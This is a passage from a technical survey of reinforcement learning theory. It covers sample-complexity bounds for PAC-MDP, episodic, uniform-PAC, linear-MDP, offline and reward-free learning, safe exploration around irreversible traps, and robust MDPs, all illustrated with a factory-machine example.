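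For episodes of H steps, Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, construct an MDP in which one action in a tree of choices is slightly better than the others. The agent decides when to enter the tree, and the action is better only at one particular step. The agent therefore has about HSA combinations of step, state and action to check, and each takes about H²/ε² episodes, so the total is about SAH³/ε² episodes. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step of the episode, the agent doesn't have to search for the right step, and the total falls by a factor of H.

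### Where the rates stand in 2026

When transition probabilities vary from step to step within an episode, the upper and lower bounds on the number of episodes needed agree up to constants and logarithms. Steier credits *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) with confirming the rate of SAH³/ε² episodes. This does not settle the sample complexity for a discounted agent because, as Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020) point out in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, an episode can be within ε of optimal as a whole and still contain steps that are not.

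Zhang and colleagues come close to settling the discounted case as well. They prove a bound of SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) bad steps without assuming two next states, but only when ε is very small, below one over a polynomial in S, A and 1/(1 − γ). For larger ε, the exponent on 1/(1 − γ) is 5.5 instead of 3. At γ = 0.9, this weaker bound is smaller than Lattimore and Hutter's general one only in environments with more than about 316 states.

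With a generative model, the remaining difficulty was also the limited range of ε. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) reviews the restrictions. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' result for policies holds only for ε up to about 1/√((1 − γ)S). With 1,000 states and γ = 0.99, this limit is a shortfall of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. Later work widened the range, in some cases by adding small random changes to the rewards.

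Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, cover the whole range with the plain model-based approach. Their rate is SA ln(SA/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²), and they prove a matching lower bound for learners that fix in advance how many times they sample each state-action pair. They also report gaps in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' lower-bound proof. For learners that choose each query based on earlier answers, the established lower bound replaces ln(SA/δ) with ln(1/δ), which is about half as large in the ten-state example.

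The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its last column uses S = 10, A = 4, ε = 1 and a horizon of 10.

| Bound | What it counts | Rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, R-MAX (Strehl and colleagues) | Bad steps | S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 400 million |
| Upper, Delayed Q-learning (Strehl and colleagues) | Bad steps | SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | 4 billion |
| Upper, two next states (Lattimore and Hutter) | Bad steps | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | 40,000 |
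| Upper, any environment (Lattimore and Hutter) | Bad steps | S²A/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | 400,000 |
| Upper, every ε (Zhang and colleagues) | Bad steps | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)^5.5) | 13 million |
| Lower (Lattimore and Hutter) | Bad steps | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | 40,000 |
| Upper, generative model (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues; every ε, Zurek and Chen) | Samples | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 40,000 |
| Lower, generative model (Zurek and Chen) | Samples | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 40,000 |
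| Upper, episodic (Steier) | Episodes | SAH³/ε² | 40,000 episodes |
| Lower, episodic (Darwiche Domingues and colleagues) | Episodes | SAH³/ε² | 40,000 episodes |

The rates describe how the need for data grows, but they are a poor guide to how much data to collect. Zurek and Chen's theorem has a constant of 37², or 1,369. With that constant, it gives a sample size of about 518 million for the ten-state example, while the cruder calculation with the simulation lemma gives 8.8 million. For an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the sharper theorem gives the smaller number only when the horizon exceeds about 480 steps.

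## Which mistakes does the PAC-MDP promise allow?

The PAC-MDP definition limits how many bad steps an agent takes. As Strehl and colleagues acknowledge, it does not limit when those steps come or how bad they are. With ε = 1, a step counts as one mistake whether the agent is 1.1 or 9 below optimal. Mistakes can also follow years of good behavior. Suppose a power cut puts the factory machine into a Restarting state about once a year. R-MAX experiments in each state until it has tried every action there m times, so it would still be experimenting with restarts after m years.

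The definition also compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, whatever the agent did to get there. This matters most when the agent can take an action it cannot undo.

### A setting that breaks the machine at once

Suppose the machine has a third setting, Overload, which earns 1 and always breaks the machine. With γ = 0.9, choosing Overload on a working machine is worth 1, while always choosing Fast is worth 10. R-MAX initially values all three settings at 10, so it may pick Overload first. If it does, its shortfall on that step is 9, which counts as one mistake. It makes no more mistakes, because every policy is worth 0 from Broken and the agent is therefore optimal from the second step on.

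Trying the other settings first only delays the breakdown. After m tries of each, the agent's value estimate for Careful has dropped to 9.8, while its estimates for Fast and Overload are still 10. In a faster version of R-MAX that Strehl and colleagues describe, the agent prefers any action with fewer than m tries, so it now chooses Overload. For ε = 1, this adds 21 mistakes: the Overload step and the 20 Fast steps before it, which count because the agent is about to break the machine.

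An agent that always runs the machine on Careful falls 2 short of the optimal value on every step. For ε = 1 it makes infinitely many mistakes, so by the PAC-MDP count it does worse than an agent that destroys the machine on its first step.

No algorithm can avoid every trap. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible environments. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 per step and action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that begins by choosing a with probability q falls into the trap at once with probability 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second, and one of these is at least a half. It therefore cannot guarantee low regret in both, where regret is the total reward lost compared with following the best policy from the start. A PAC-MDP algorithm can still satisfy its guarantee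 in both, because every action in the trap gives the same reward, so none counts as a mistake.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) find the same flaw in a different standard, which requires an agent to become optimal eventually in any environment that a computer could simulate. They remark that an agent in a trap meets this standard too. They also prove that an agent guaranteed to meet it will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which for a capable agent would be a severe loss of general ability. This happens because the agent has to keep trying everything, since any neglected option might be the best. The theorem assumes that no course of action yields nearly the maximum reward forever, so it does not cover the factory machine, where Fast does.

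### Assuming that every state can be reached again

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) note in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that almost all proposed exploration methods rely on ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. Under this assumption, the agent can recover from any mistake, although recovery may be slow.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, use the diameter D to measure how slow it can be to get from one state to another. For any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in at most D steps on average. With S states and A actions, their algorithm's regret after T steps is at most about DS√(AT). Suppose a mechanic takes 1,000 steps on average to repair a broken machine, so that D = 1,000. With two states and three settings to choose from, the bound drops below T, the most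 that any agent could lose, only after 12 million steps, even ignoring constants and logarithms. If nobody repairs the machine, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

Episodic learning makes a similar assumption when every episode starts with a working machine. That is reasonable for a simulator, or for a factory that can afford to scrap machines. Kosoy gives spacecraft and surgery as examples where it fails, if no simulation is accurate enough to train in. Cohen and colleagues add that this assumption is more dangerous than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but an algorithm that assumes every mistake is reversible can fail catastrophically when a mistake can't be undone.

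### Exploring only where there is a way back

Under Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety, an agent must have at least a given chance of returning to its home state if someone recalls it at a random moment. The agent calculates this chance from a belief, a probability distribution over possible environments. If the belief gives Overload a 10 percent chance of destroying the machine, a required return chance of 95 percent rules Overload out, while 85 percent allows a single try.

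The definition requires a single return policy that works often enough across the whole belief, not just a way back in each possible environment. Suppose the way back is the upper road in half of the environments and the lower road in the other half. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in may take the wrong road.

Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm imposes a stricter condition that is easier to check, so it may rule out some safe exploration. In their experiments, which included simulated Martian terrain, it still explored better than standard methods, which can get stuck.

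The bigger limitation is that the agent can avoid Overload only if it knows something about it before trying it, for example because its belief connects the effects of Overload with those of Fast. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* presents a 2016 method that needs less computation and explores outward from points already known to be safe. Someone has to supply those points, and the environment must be finite and deterministic.

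### Asking a mentor

Another source of knowledge is an advisor, either a person or a trusted program, that can act on the agent's behalf. Kosoy's algorithm treats an action as safe only if the advisor might have taken it under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise lets the advisor act. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have some minimum chance of choosing the best action. The agent can then outperform its advisor and slowly approach the optimum as the horizon grows. The bound on the share of reward it loses shrinks with (1 − γ)^(1/4), so a tenfold reduction requires a horizon 10,000 times as long. The result also covers only a finite set of hypotheses about the environment.

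*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a mentor with worst-case planning. The agent weights possible models of the world by how well each one fits its experience. It keeps the most probable models, enough to cover, say, 95 percent of the total weight, and chooses the policy whose lowest value across these models is highest. If Overload destroys the machine in one of them, the agent has good reason to avoid Overload. The agent rarely tries anything new, so it defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward.

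In the long run, Cohen and Hutter's agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking for help falls to 0. If it is pessimistic enough, it will also probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even one its designers did not think of. However, the agent's calculation is intractable in general, and the guarantees require the true world to be among its models. The performance guarantee is also only to match the mentor, so if the mentor always chooses Careful, an agent that earns 8 instead of 10 satisfies it.

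Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general even an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. The agent asks a mentor for help when its state is too different from those where it has already received relevant advice. This works if advice for one state is nearly as good in similar states, and if the agent can measure similarity perfectly. The reward lost relative to the mentor and the number of questions over T steps then both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the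 number of dimensions that describe a state. Leaving constants aside, the agent asks for help on 3 percent of the first million steps when n = 1, and on 53 percent when n = 10.

### Stopping with one good policy

Other theorists still assume that each episode starts afresh, but strengthen the learning guarantee. In best-policy identification, which Darwiche Domingues and colleagues define alongside PAC-MDP, the algorithm has a rule for when to stop collecting episodes. It then recommends one policy, which must be close to optimal with high probability. A factory operator can therefore let the algorithm ruin machines in a workshop while it learns, then install the recommended policy on the machines that matter once it stops.

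The sample complexity here is the number of episodes before the algorithm stops. In the hardest environments, it grows at the same rate as the PAC-MDP count. The guarantee does not limit how badly the agent behaves before the algorithm stops, and the policy does not improve afterwards.

### Every level of accuracy at once

An ordinary PAC-MDP algorithm receives ε in advance and doesn't have to get closer to optimal than that. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that such an algorithm can remain more than ε/2 below optimal in every episode, and that many do because they stop learning once they reach their target.

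A bound on regret has a different weakness, since it can allow an unlimited number of serious mistakes. Suppose a hospital's algorithm chooses the worst possible treatment in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best one in all other episodes. After T episodes it has made about √T mistakes, so its regret grows at the usual √T rate even though it never stops treating some patients badly.

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill propose a stronger standard, uniform-PAC, which limits how often mistakes of each size occur. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε must stay below a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and ln(1/δ), for every ε at once. If the bound is 1,000,000/ε², at most 10,000 episodes fall short by more than 10, and at most a million by more than 1. Uniform-PAC also implies that the shortfall converges to 0 and yields a bound on regret.

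Their algorithm, UBEV, achieves this by changing the margin that optimistic algorithms add to each action's estimated value to allow for sampling error. In several earlier algorithms, this margin is proportional to √(ln T/n), where T is the number of episodes so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in a given state. While the agent neglects an action, n stays the same but T grows, so the margin widens until the agent tries the action again, and this cycle repeats forever. UBEV's margin is roughly proportional to √(ln ln n/n), which does not depend on T, so it does not widen while the agent neglects an action.

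### A certificate before each episode

A doctor cannot tell from a uniform-PAC bound whether the next episode will be one of the bad ones. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method in which the algorithm outputs, before each episode, its policy, an interval for the policy's value, and an upper limit on the policy's shortfall. With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval and the limit are both correct in every episode. The stronger version of the guarantee also gives a finite bound, for any given ε, on the number of episodes with a certified limit above ε.

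An optimistic algorithm already calculates an upper limit on the best achievable value. It can use the same data to calculate a lower limit on the value of its current policy, and the difference between the two limits is the certificate. If the limits are 9.6 and 7.1, the policy is at most 2.5 below optimal. A factory that tolerates a shortfall of only 1 could have a person run the machine for that episode. Steier recommends this kind of rule for deployment.

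For a ten-step episode and an agent with no data, the limits are 10 and 0, a gap that shows how little the agent knows. Narrowing it still requires collecting data. The certificate also covers only the expected total reward, so even an optimal policy with a certified shortfall near 0 can have a disastrous episode through bad luck.

When the transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode, the number of episodes needed grows with SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε. The first term matches the best possible rate, but the second can be much larger. With 10 states, 4 actions, H = 10 and ε = 1, the first term is 4,000 and the second is 400,000. With the same S, A and H, the first term is larger only when ε is below 0.01.

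### The environment still has to stay fixed

Best-policy identification, uniform-PAC bounds and certificates compare the agent with the best policy for the environment that supplied the data. Like the proof for R-MAX, their proofs assume that old samples remain valid.

Suppose a learner has chosen Fast 10,000 times without a breakdown, and the factory then moves to the hotter hall, where Fast breaks the machine 10 percent of the time. A certificate based on the old samples would put Fast's shortfall near 0, but the true value is 2.74. If the factory replaces each broken machine and the learner pools all its samples, about 385 machines will break before its estimated breakdown rate for Fast passes 2.8 percent, the rate above which Careful is the better setting.

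Dann, Li and colleagues allow episodes to differ in ways that the agent can observe. In their medical example, each patient's background affects the transition probabilities through a linear formula. The backgrounds can arrive in any order, even one an adversary chooses, but the formula's unknown coefficients must stay the same. If the factory records the temperature of the hall and the temperature's effect fits such a formula, a certificate can take the move into account, but it cannot account for changes that nobody records.

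Jaksch and colleagues also analyze an environment that changes a fixed number of times, ℓ. A modified version of their algorithm has regret of about ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3) DS√A. For one change in a million steps, this is ten times their bound for an unchanging environment. This bound applies to an agent that keeps learning after the change. A fixed policy has only the weaker guarantee from the simulation lemma.

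## Does the guarantee cover states and tasks the learner has not met?

An agent can meet a new state or a new task even if the transition probabilities never change. A PAC-MDP guarantee still holds in new states, but only because it allows the agent to choose badly while it tries out the actions there.

### One entry for every state and action

The algorithms these bounds apply to keep a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. A sample of one pair improves the estimate of only that pair's transition probabilities. After a million samples of other pairs, R-MAX still gives an untried pair its starting value.

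If nothing connects the state-action pairs, any untried pair could be the best one, so the agent has to try them all, whatever table-based method it uses. The bounds therefore grow with the number of pairs, SA, which is often too large for this to be feasible. A black-and-white camera image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible states, about 10^30. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that in large problems an agent never visits most states, or even states close to them.

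### Carrying knowledge to unseen states

An algorithm can't predict anything about an untried pair without an assumption that connects that pair to ones the agent has tried. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has relatively few adjustable numbers. In practice the formula is often a neural network, but the clearest guarantees are for linear formulas.

Suppose the factory machine cuts metal, and each step brings a new batch of random hardness h, which a gauge measures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. Hardness affects only the chance that Fast breaks the machine. With 1,001 gauge readings for a working machine, plus Broken, there are 1,002 states and 2,004 pairs. An engineer who believes that the risk rises in a straight line with hardness can describe every pair with four numbers, called features:

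| State and setting | Features |
|---|---|
| Working, Careful | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Working at hardness h, Fast | (0, 1 − h, h, 0) |
| Broken, either setting | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

If Fast breaks the machine 1 percent of the time on the softest metal and 11 percent on the hardest, the predicted risk at h = 0.4 is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5 percent. The agent can make this prediction without having seen a batch of that hardness.

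The example is a linear MDP. In the definition that Jin, Wang and colleagues use, each pair has a known list of d features φ₁(s, a), …, φ_d(s, a), and

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) μᵢ(s′) and r(s, a) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) θᵢ,

where the sums run over the d features and the agent knows neither μ nor θ. An ordinary table is the special case with one feature per pair, so that d = SA and nothing carries over from one pair to another.

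This assumption has a strong consequence. For any function V of the next state,

r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) [θᵢ + Σ μᵢ(s′) V(s′)].

The brackets contain d numbers that do not depend on s or a, so the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is linear in the features for any V. The agent therefore only has to learn d weights for each step of an episode.

Jin, Wang and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-UCB, works backwards from the last step, using least squares to fit weights that predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It then adds a bonus of β/√m and chooses the action with the highest total. Here β is a constant and m is the effective number of samples with similar features. In the factory, samples at hardness 0.3 and 0.5 also reduce the bonus at 0.4.

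After T steps, the regret of LSVI-UCB is at most about √(d³H³T), which does not depend on the number of states or actions. Steier gives the corresponding PAC rate as d³H⁴/ε² episodes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) improves the regret over K episodes to d√(H³K), the best possible rate up to logarithms. Dividing this regret by K gives an average shortfall of ε per episode after about d²H³/ε² episodes. For the metal-cutting machine with H = 10 and ε = 1, that is 16,000 episodes before constants and logarithms, while the rate for tables gives 2 million. A gauge with finer steps would increase only the number for tables.

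This guarantee depends on the linear formula being right. If the true transition probabilities are within a total variation distance ζ of a linear model, Jin, Wang and colleagues' regret bound increases by about ζdHT, or ζdH² per episode. With d = 4 and H = 10, an error of ζ = 0.025 makes this term 10, which is the entire reward available in an episode, and more data does not reduce it. The agent also has to know the features. *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs* (Cheng and Liang, 2023) proves that learning is strictly harder when the features are unknown, even if the environment has the same linear form.

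*Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) proposes a more general measure of difficulty for formulas that are not linear. A candidate value function's Bellman residual is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. The Bellman–Eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which, for each new policy, some candidate has a large average residual under that policy but almost no average residual under the earlier ones. It therefore limits how often a candidate can fit everything the agent has seen and still be wrong under the next policy. For linear MDPs it is about d. The paper's algorithm, GOLF, needs a number of samples that is polynomial in this dimension and independent of the number of states, if the class of candidates also meets a condition called completeness.

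### When good features are not enough

A linear MDP's features must describe the whole environment, which is a strong assumption. An agent that knew only the best action values, meaning the value of taking each action and behaving optimally afterwards, could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value. Features that describe those values well might therefore seem sufficient.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a good representation is not sufficient. Their environment is a binary tree in which the agent turns left or right at each step, and only one of the final states has a reward. A tree with 41 levels has 2^40 final states, about 1.1 trillion, and an agent without further information has to search through them.

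If each final state has a random feature vector of length 1, about 22,000 dimensions are enough to keep the inner product of any two vectors below 0.1 in size, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If the weights equal the rewarding state's vector, the linear formula gives 1 for that state and a number within 0.1 of zero for every other. So 22,000 weights predict a trillion values to within 0.1. But the agent does not know the weights, and the random features do not indicate where the reward is, so the agent still has to search the tree, even if it knows every transition probability and can jump to any state.

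The features fail here because their error is too large given how many there are. Du and colleagues prove that the number of samples can be exponential in the horizon once the error exceeds about √(H/d), even if the features approximate the action values of every policy to within that error. Features with a smaller error can help. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) reports that an agent with a generative model can then efficiently find a policy whose shortfall is about √d times the error. In the tree, √d times the error is about 15, which is useless as a guarantee when the largest reward is 1.

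Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári study features that give the optimal action values with no error. The agent still needs a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H, even with a generative model. In their environment, every state has the same very large set of actions, whose feature vectors are nearly perpendicular. One secret action is best everywhere. It gives a reward and leads to a state where no further reward is possible. Most other actions lead one level deeper into a tree and give no reward until the last level, where the rewards are random and their averages depend very slightly on which action is the secret one. The agent must either test exponentially many actions at the top or average exponentially many noisy rewards at the bottom. A wrong first action lowers the expected total reward by at least 1/4.

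Weisz and colleagues also prove that least-squares value iteration succeeds with about H⁵d^(H+1)/ε² samples. With d = 4, H = 10 and ε = 1, that is about 420 billion samples.

Being able to represent the best policy is not enough for efficient learning either. Du and colleagues construct environments in which a linear rule picks the best action in every state by a clear margin, yet learning still takes exponentially many samples. An agent that watches an expert follow the best policy needs only polynomially many, because the expert shows it the states that matter.

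The table collects results that Du and colleagues and Weisz and colleagues prove or review.

| What the features describe | Setting | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions and rewards, exactly | Any | Polynomial |
| Action values of every policy, exactly | Generative model | Polynomial |
| Best action values, exactly | Nothing is random | Polynomial |
| Best action values, exactly | Random rewards | Exponential |
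| Action values of every policy, with an error above about √(H/d) | Any | Exponential |
| Best policy, exactly | Any | Exponential |

### The assumption that matters, and whether data can confirm it

Two conditions help explain the table. Realizability requires the class of candidate functions to contain the best action values. Completeness is a stronger condition, which requires that putting any candidate into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation produces another candidate. Linear MDPs satisfy both conditions, as the equation for an arbitrary V shows, but Weisz and colleagues' environment satisfies only realizability.

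Completeness matters because an agent that works backwards fits its formula to the reward plus its own imperfect estimate for the next step, not to the true values. If the formula can represent that combination, the errors of successive steps add up; otherwise they can multiply. Learning can also be easy without completeness if the environment has no randomness or has a low Bellman–Eluder dimension. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi show that an older algorithm, OLIVE, learns in the low-dimension case without completeness, though it needs more samples. But every easy case requires something beyond a formula that describes the best values well.

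Steier says that completeness can rarely be checked in practice, and suggests a partial test, which is to collect data with a random policy, fit value functions to part of it, and measure the Bellman residuals on the rest. If the residuals grow with the horizon, the features are inadequate.

Passing the test proves much less. In the 41-level tree, a million random episodes have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the reward. If they miss it, every reward in the data is zero, and a value function that is zero everywhere fits perfectly, although the best policy is worth 1. Similarly, if the cutting machine jams only on metal of hardness 0.4 to 0.5, samples from softer and harder batches can fit a straight line perfectly. The guarantee requires the assumption to hold in states the agent has not visited, where the data cannot test it.

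Choosing a more flexible formula is a risky remedy. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) note that adding a single function to a class can destroy its completeness, because the Bellman update of the new function may lie outside the class. Realizability, by contrast, can only get easier to satisfy as the class grows.

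### Learning from a fixed dataset

When an agent learns from a fixed log, its guarantee depends on coverage. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with a coefficient,

C⋆ = max over (s, a) of d⋆(s, a)/d^b(s, a).

Here d⋆(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the best policy spends on the pair (s, a), and d^b(s, a) is the pair's share of the log. The coefficient C⋆ is at least 1, and it equals 1 when the log matches the best policy exactly. On the original factory machine, the best policy always uses Fast. If Fast on a working machine makes up 1 percent of the log, C⋆ is 100.

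*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes how a log with poor coverage can mislead an agent, a problem it calls spurious correlation. Suppose a factory has used one setting 1,000 times and 100 other settings once each. The first earns 1 on average and the others earn 0, with random noise of standard deviation 1. In the log, the first setting's average will be close to 1, but the highest average among the other 100 will typically be about 2.5. An agent that picks the setting with the highest average will almost certainly choose a bad one, because that average comes from a single noisy trial.

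Pessimism corrects for this. For a discounted environment, Li and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. Count the samples of each pair and estimate its transition probabilities.
2. Give each pair a penalty b(s, a) that is very likely to exceed the estimation error. It shrinks roughly with 1/√n for a pair with n samples and is close to its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), for a pair with none.
3. Solve the Bellman equation with the penalty subtracted from the value of each pair, and replace any negative result with 0.
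4. In each state, choose the action with the highest penalised value.

In the example with 101 settings, a penalty of 3.5/√n exceeds all the estimation errors at once with probability 95 percent. After the penalty, the well-tested setting still scores about 0.9, while the luckiest estimate among the others drops from 2.5 to −1.

Jin, Yang and Wang prove that the resulting shortfall is at most twice the total penalty that the best policy would collect along its path. The penalty counts twice because the best policy can lose that much to estimation error and again to the penalty itself. The learned policy's penalised value is probably no higher than its true value, so lucky estimates are unlikely to make the policy look better than it is. Missing data about bad actions does no harm, since the bound counts only penalties on the best policy's path. R-MAX's opposite approach makes sense only for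 an agent that can try the untried state-action pairs. However, pessimism protects only against missing data, because the proof requires the log to come from the environment where the policy will run.

Li and colleagues' algorithm needs about SC⋆/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. They also prove a matching lower bound, using a version of the coefficient that caps d⋆(s, a) at 1/S. For the factory machine with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, this version gives 2.5 million rows if 1 percent of them show Fast, and 250 million if 0.01 percent do. About 25,000 rows show Fast in both cases, and the rest are needed only because Fast is so rare in the log. These figures leave out the constant in the upper bound, which is about 3 million, so they show how the requirement grows but not how much data to collect.

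If the log contains no rows about Fast, C⋆ is infinite and no guarantee holds. Suppose Careful is safe and worth 8 on each of two machines. Fast is safe and worth 10 on the first, but on the second it earns 1 and breaks the machine at once. A log of Careful alone looks the same for both machines, however many rows it has, so any algorithm must treat them alike. No policy, even one that mixes the two settings, comes within 1.9 of the best value on both. A pessimistic agent chooses Careful, which is optimal on the second machine and 2 below the best value on the first.

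Assuming some structure in the problem can fill some of these gaps. In a linear MDP, the log has to cover the best policy's features rather than each of its states. On the metal-cutting machine, the agent could then also learn about medium batches from rows about soft and hard ones. When the log covers the features well, Jin, Yang and Wang's bound on the shortfall is about d^(3/2)H²/√K after K episodes.

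With weaker assumptions, even complete coverage may not be enough. In one of Foster and colleagues' hard environments, the log covers, to within a factor of 16, everything that any policy can reach, and the agent is given two candidate functions that include every policy's value function. The agent still needs a number of samples that grows with S^(1/3), because the log also contains states that no policy can reach, and these make different environments look alike. Under the same assumptions, an agent that could query a generative model would learn efficiently. For offline learning, the usual way to restore the guarantee is to assume completeness.

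### Tasks that arrive after the data

An agent that explored only to maximise one reward may know little about the states that matter when the reward changes, for example because customers begin to pay for quality. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) therefore let the agent explore without a reward. The agent must then find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it is given, without collecting more data, and the guarantee covers all possible rewards at once.

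Their algorithm first explores using artificial rewards. For each state and each step of the episode, it sets a reward of 1 for reaching that state at that step and 0 for everything else, then runs a standard learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then runs a random mixture of all these policies and estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded data. When a real reward is given, the agent only has to plan. The algorithm ignores states that no policy reaches with a probability above ε/(2SH²), because they can hardly affect the value of any policy. For 10 states, H = 10 and ε = 1, this threshold is 0.0005.

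Preparing for every reward requires more samples, by an extra factor of S. With one known reward, errors in the individual probabilities largely cancel when the agent averages over next states. Suppose an action leads to 1,000 next states with equal probability, and the agent has 10,000 samples. If half of those states, chosen in advance, give a reward of 1, the estimated average is typically off by 0.005. But if someone chooses the reward afterwards and puts it on exactly the states whose probabilities the agent has overestimated, the error is about 0.126, or 25 times as large. To guard against this, the agent has to estimate the whole distribution accurately, which requires the extra factor of S that Delayed Q-learning avoids.

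Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues prove an upper bound of about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes and a lower bound of S²AH²/ε². Later algorithms reduced the upper bound to S²AH³/ε². *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) shows that this is the best possible rate when transition probabilities vary from step to step. For 10 states, 4 actions, H = 10 and ε = 1, this rate gives 400,000 episodes, compared with 40,000 for a single known reward.

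The extra factor can disappear if the reward is known in advance to come from a list whose length is at most polynomial in S, A and H. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm then needs about SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε episodes. The first term matches the rate for a single reward, but the second is large unless ε is small. In the ten-state example, this bound is lower than the one for arbitrary rewards only when ε is below 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 10.

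## How does a robust Markov decision process prepare for changed dynamics?

An agent that explores without a reward can prepare for any reward, but its plans still rely on transition probabilities estimated in the training environment. A robust Markov decision process allows those probabilities to change too. It replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set, which contains every transition model the designer wants to guard against. The training environment, or nominal model, usually lies at the center of this set.

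Operations researchers studied versions of this problem as early as 1973. The modern form comes from two 2005 papers, Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both papers address the risk of planning as if transition probabilities estimated from limited data were exact.

A policy's robust value is its value under the worst transition probabilities in the uncertainty set U:

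V^π_rob(s) = min over P in U of V^(π,P)(s),

where V^(π,P) is the value of policy π when the transition probabilities are P. The agent looks for the policy with the highest robust value. Theorists often describe the minimum as a move by an imaginary opponent, called nature, who sees the policy and then picks the transition probabilities.

If the test environment lies in U, the policy's value there is at least its robust value. This guarantee gives a lower bound on the policy's value, whereas a PAC guarantee limits how far that value can fall below the optimal value. A robust policy can therefore satisfy its guarantee and still be far from optimal in the test environment. If the test environment lies outside U, the guarantee does not apply.

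### Robust value iteration

The robust Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one by a single minimum:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

Here U(s, a) contains the next-state distributions that the designer considers possible after action a in state s. A computer can solve the equation by robust value iteration:

1. Start with a guess for the value of every state, such as 0.
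2. For each state-action pair, find the distribution in U(s, a) that gives the lowest average value of the next state.
3. Multiply that average by γ and add the reward.
4. Set the value of each state to the highest result among its actions.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the values barely change, then choose the action with the highest result in each state.

The method converges for the same reason as ordinary value iteration. If every state's value is off by at most some amount, then any average of the values is off by at most that amount, and so is the lowest of several averages. Each round therefore still multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

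Step 2 is the new work, and it can require a search over all distributions on S states. For many uncertainty sets, a formula reduces this to a search over one number.

### The worst case in a total variation ball

Suppose U(s, a) contains every distribution within total variation distance ρ of the training distribution. The worst of these moves probability ρ from the highest-value next states, starting with the highest, to the lowest-value state.

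Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an average of 6.8. With ρ = 0.1, the worst case moves 0.1 of the probability from the best state to the worst, and the average falls to 5.8. With ρ = 0.6, it moves all 0.5 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one, and the average falls to 1.2.

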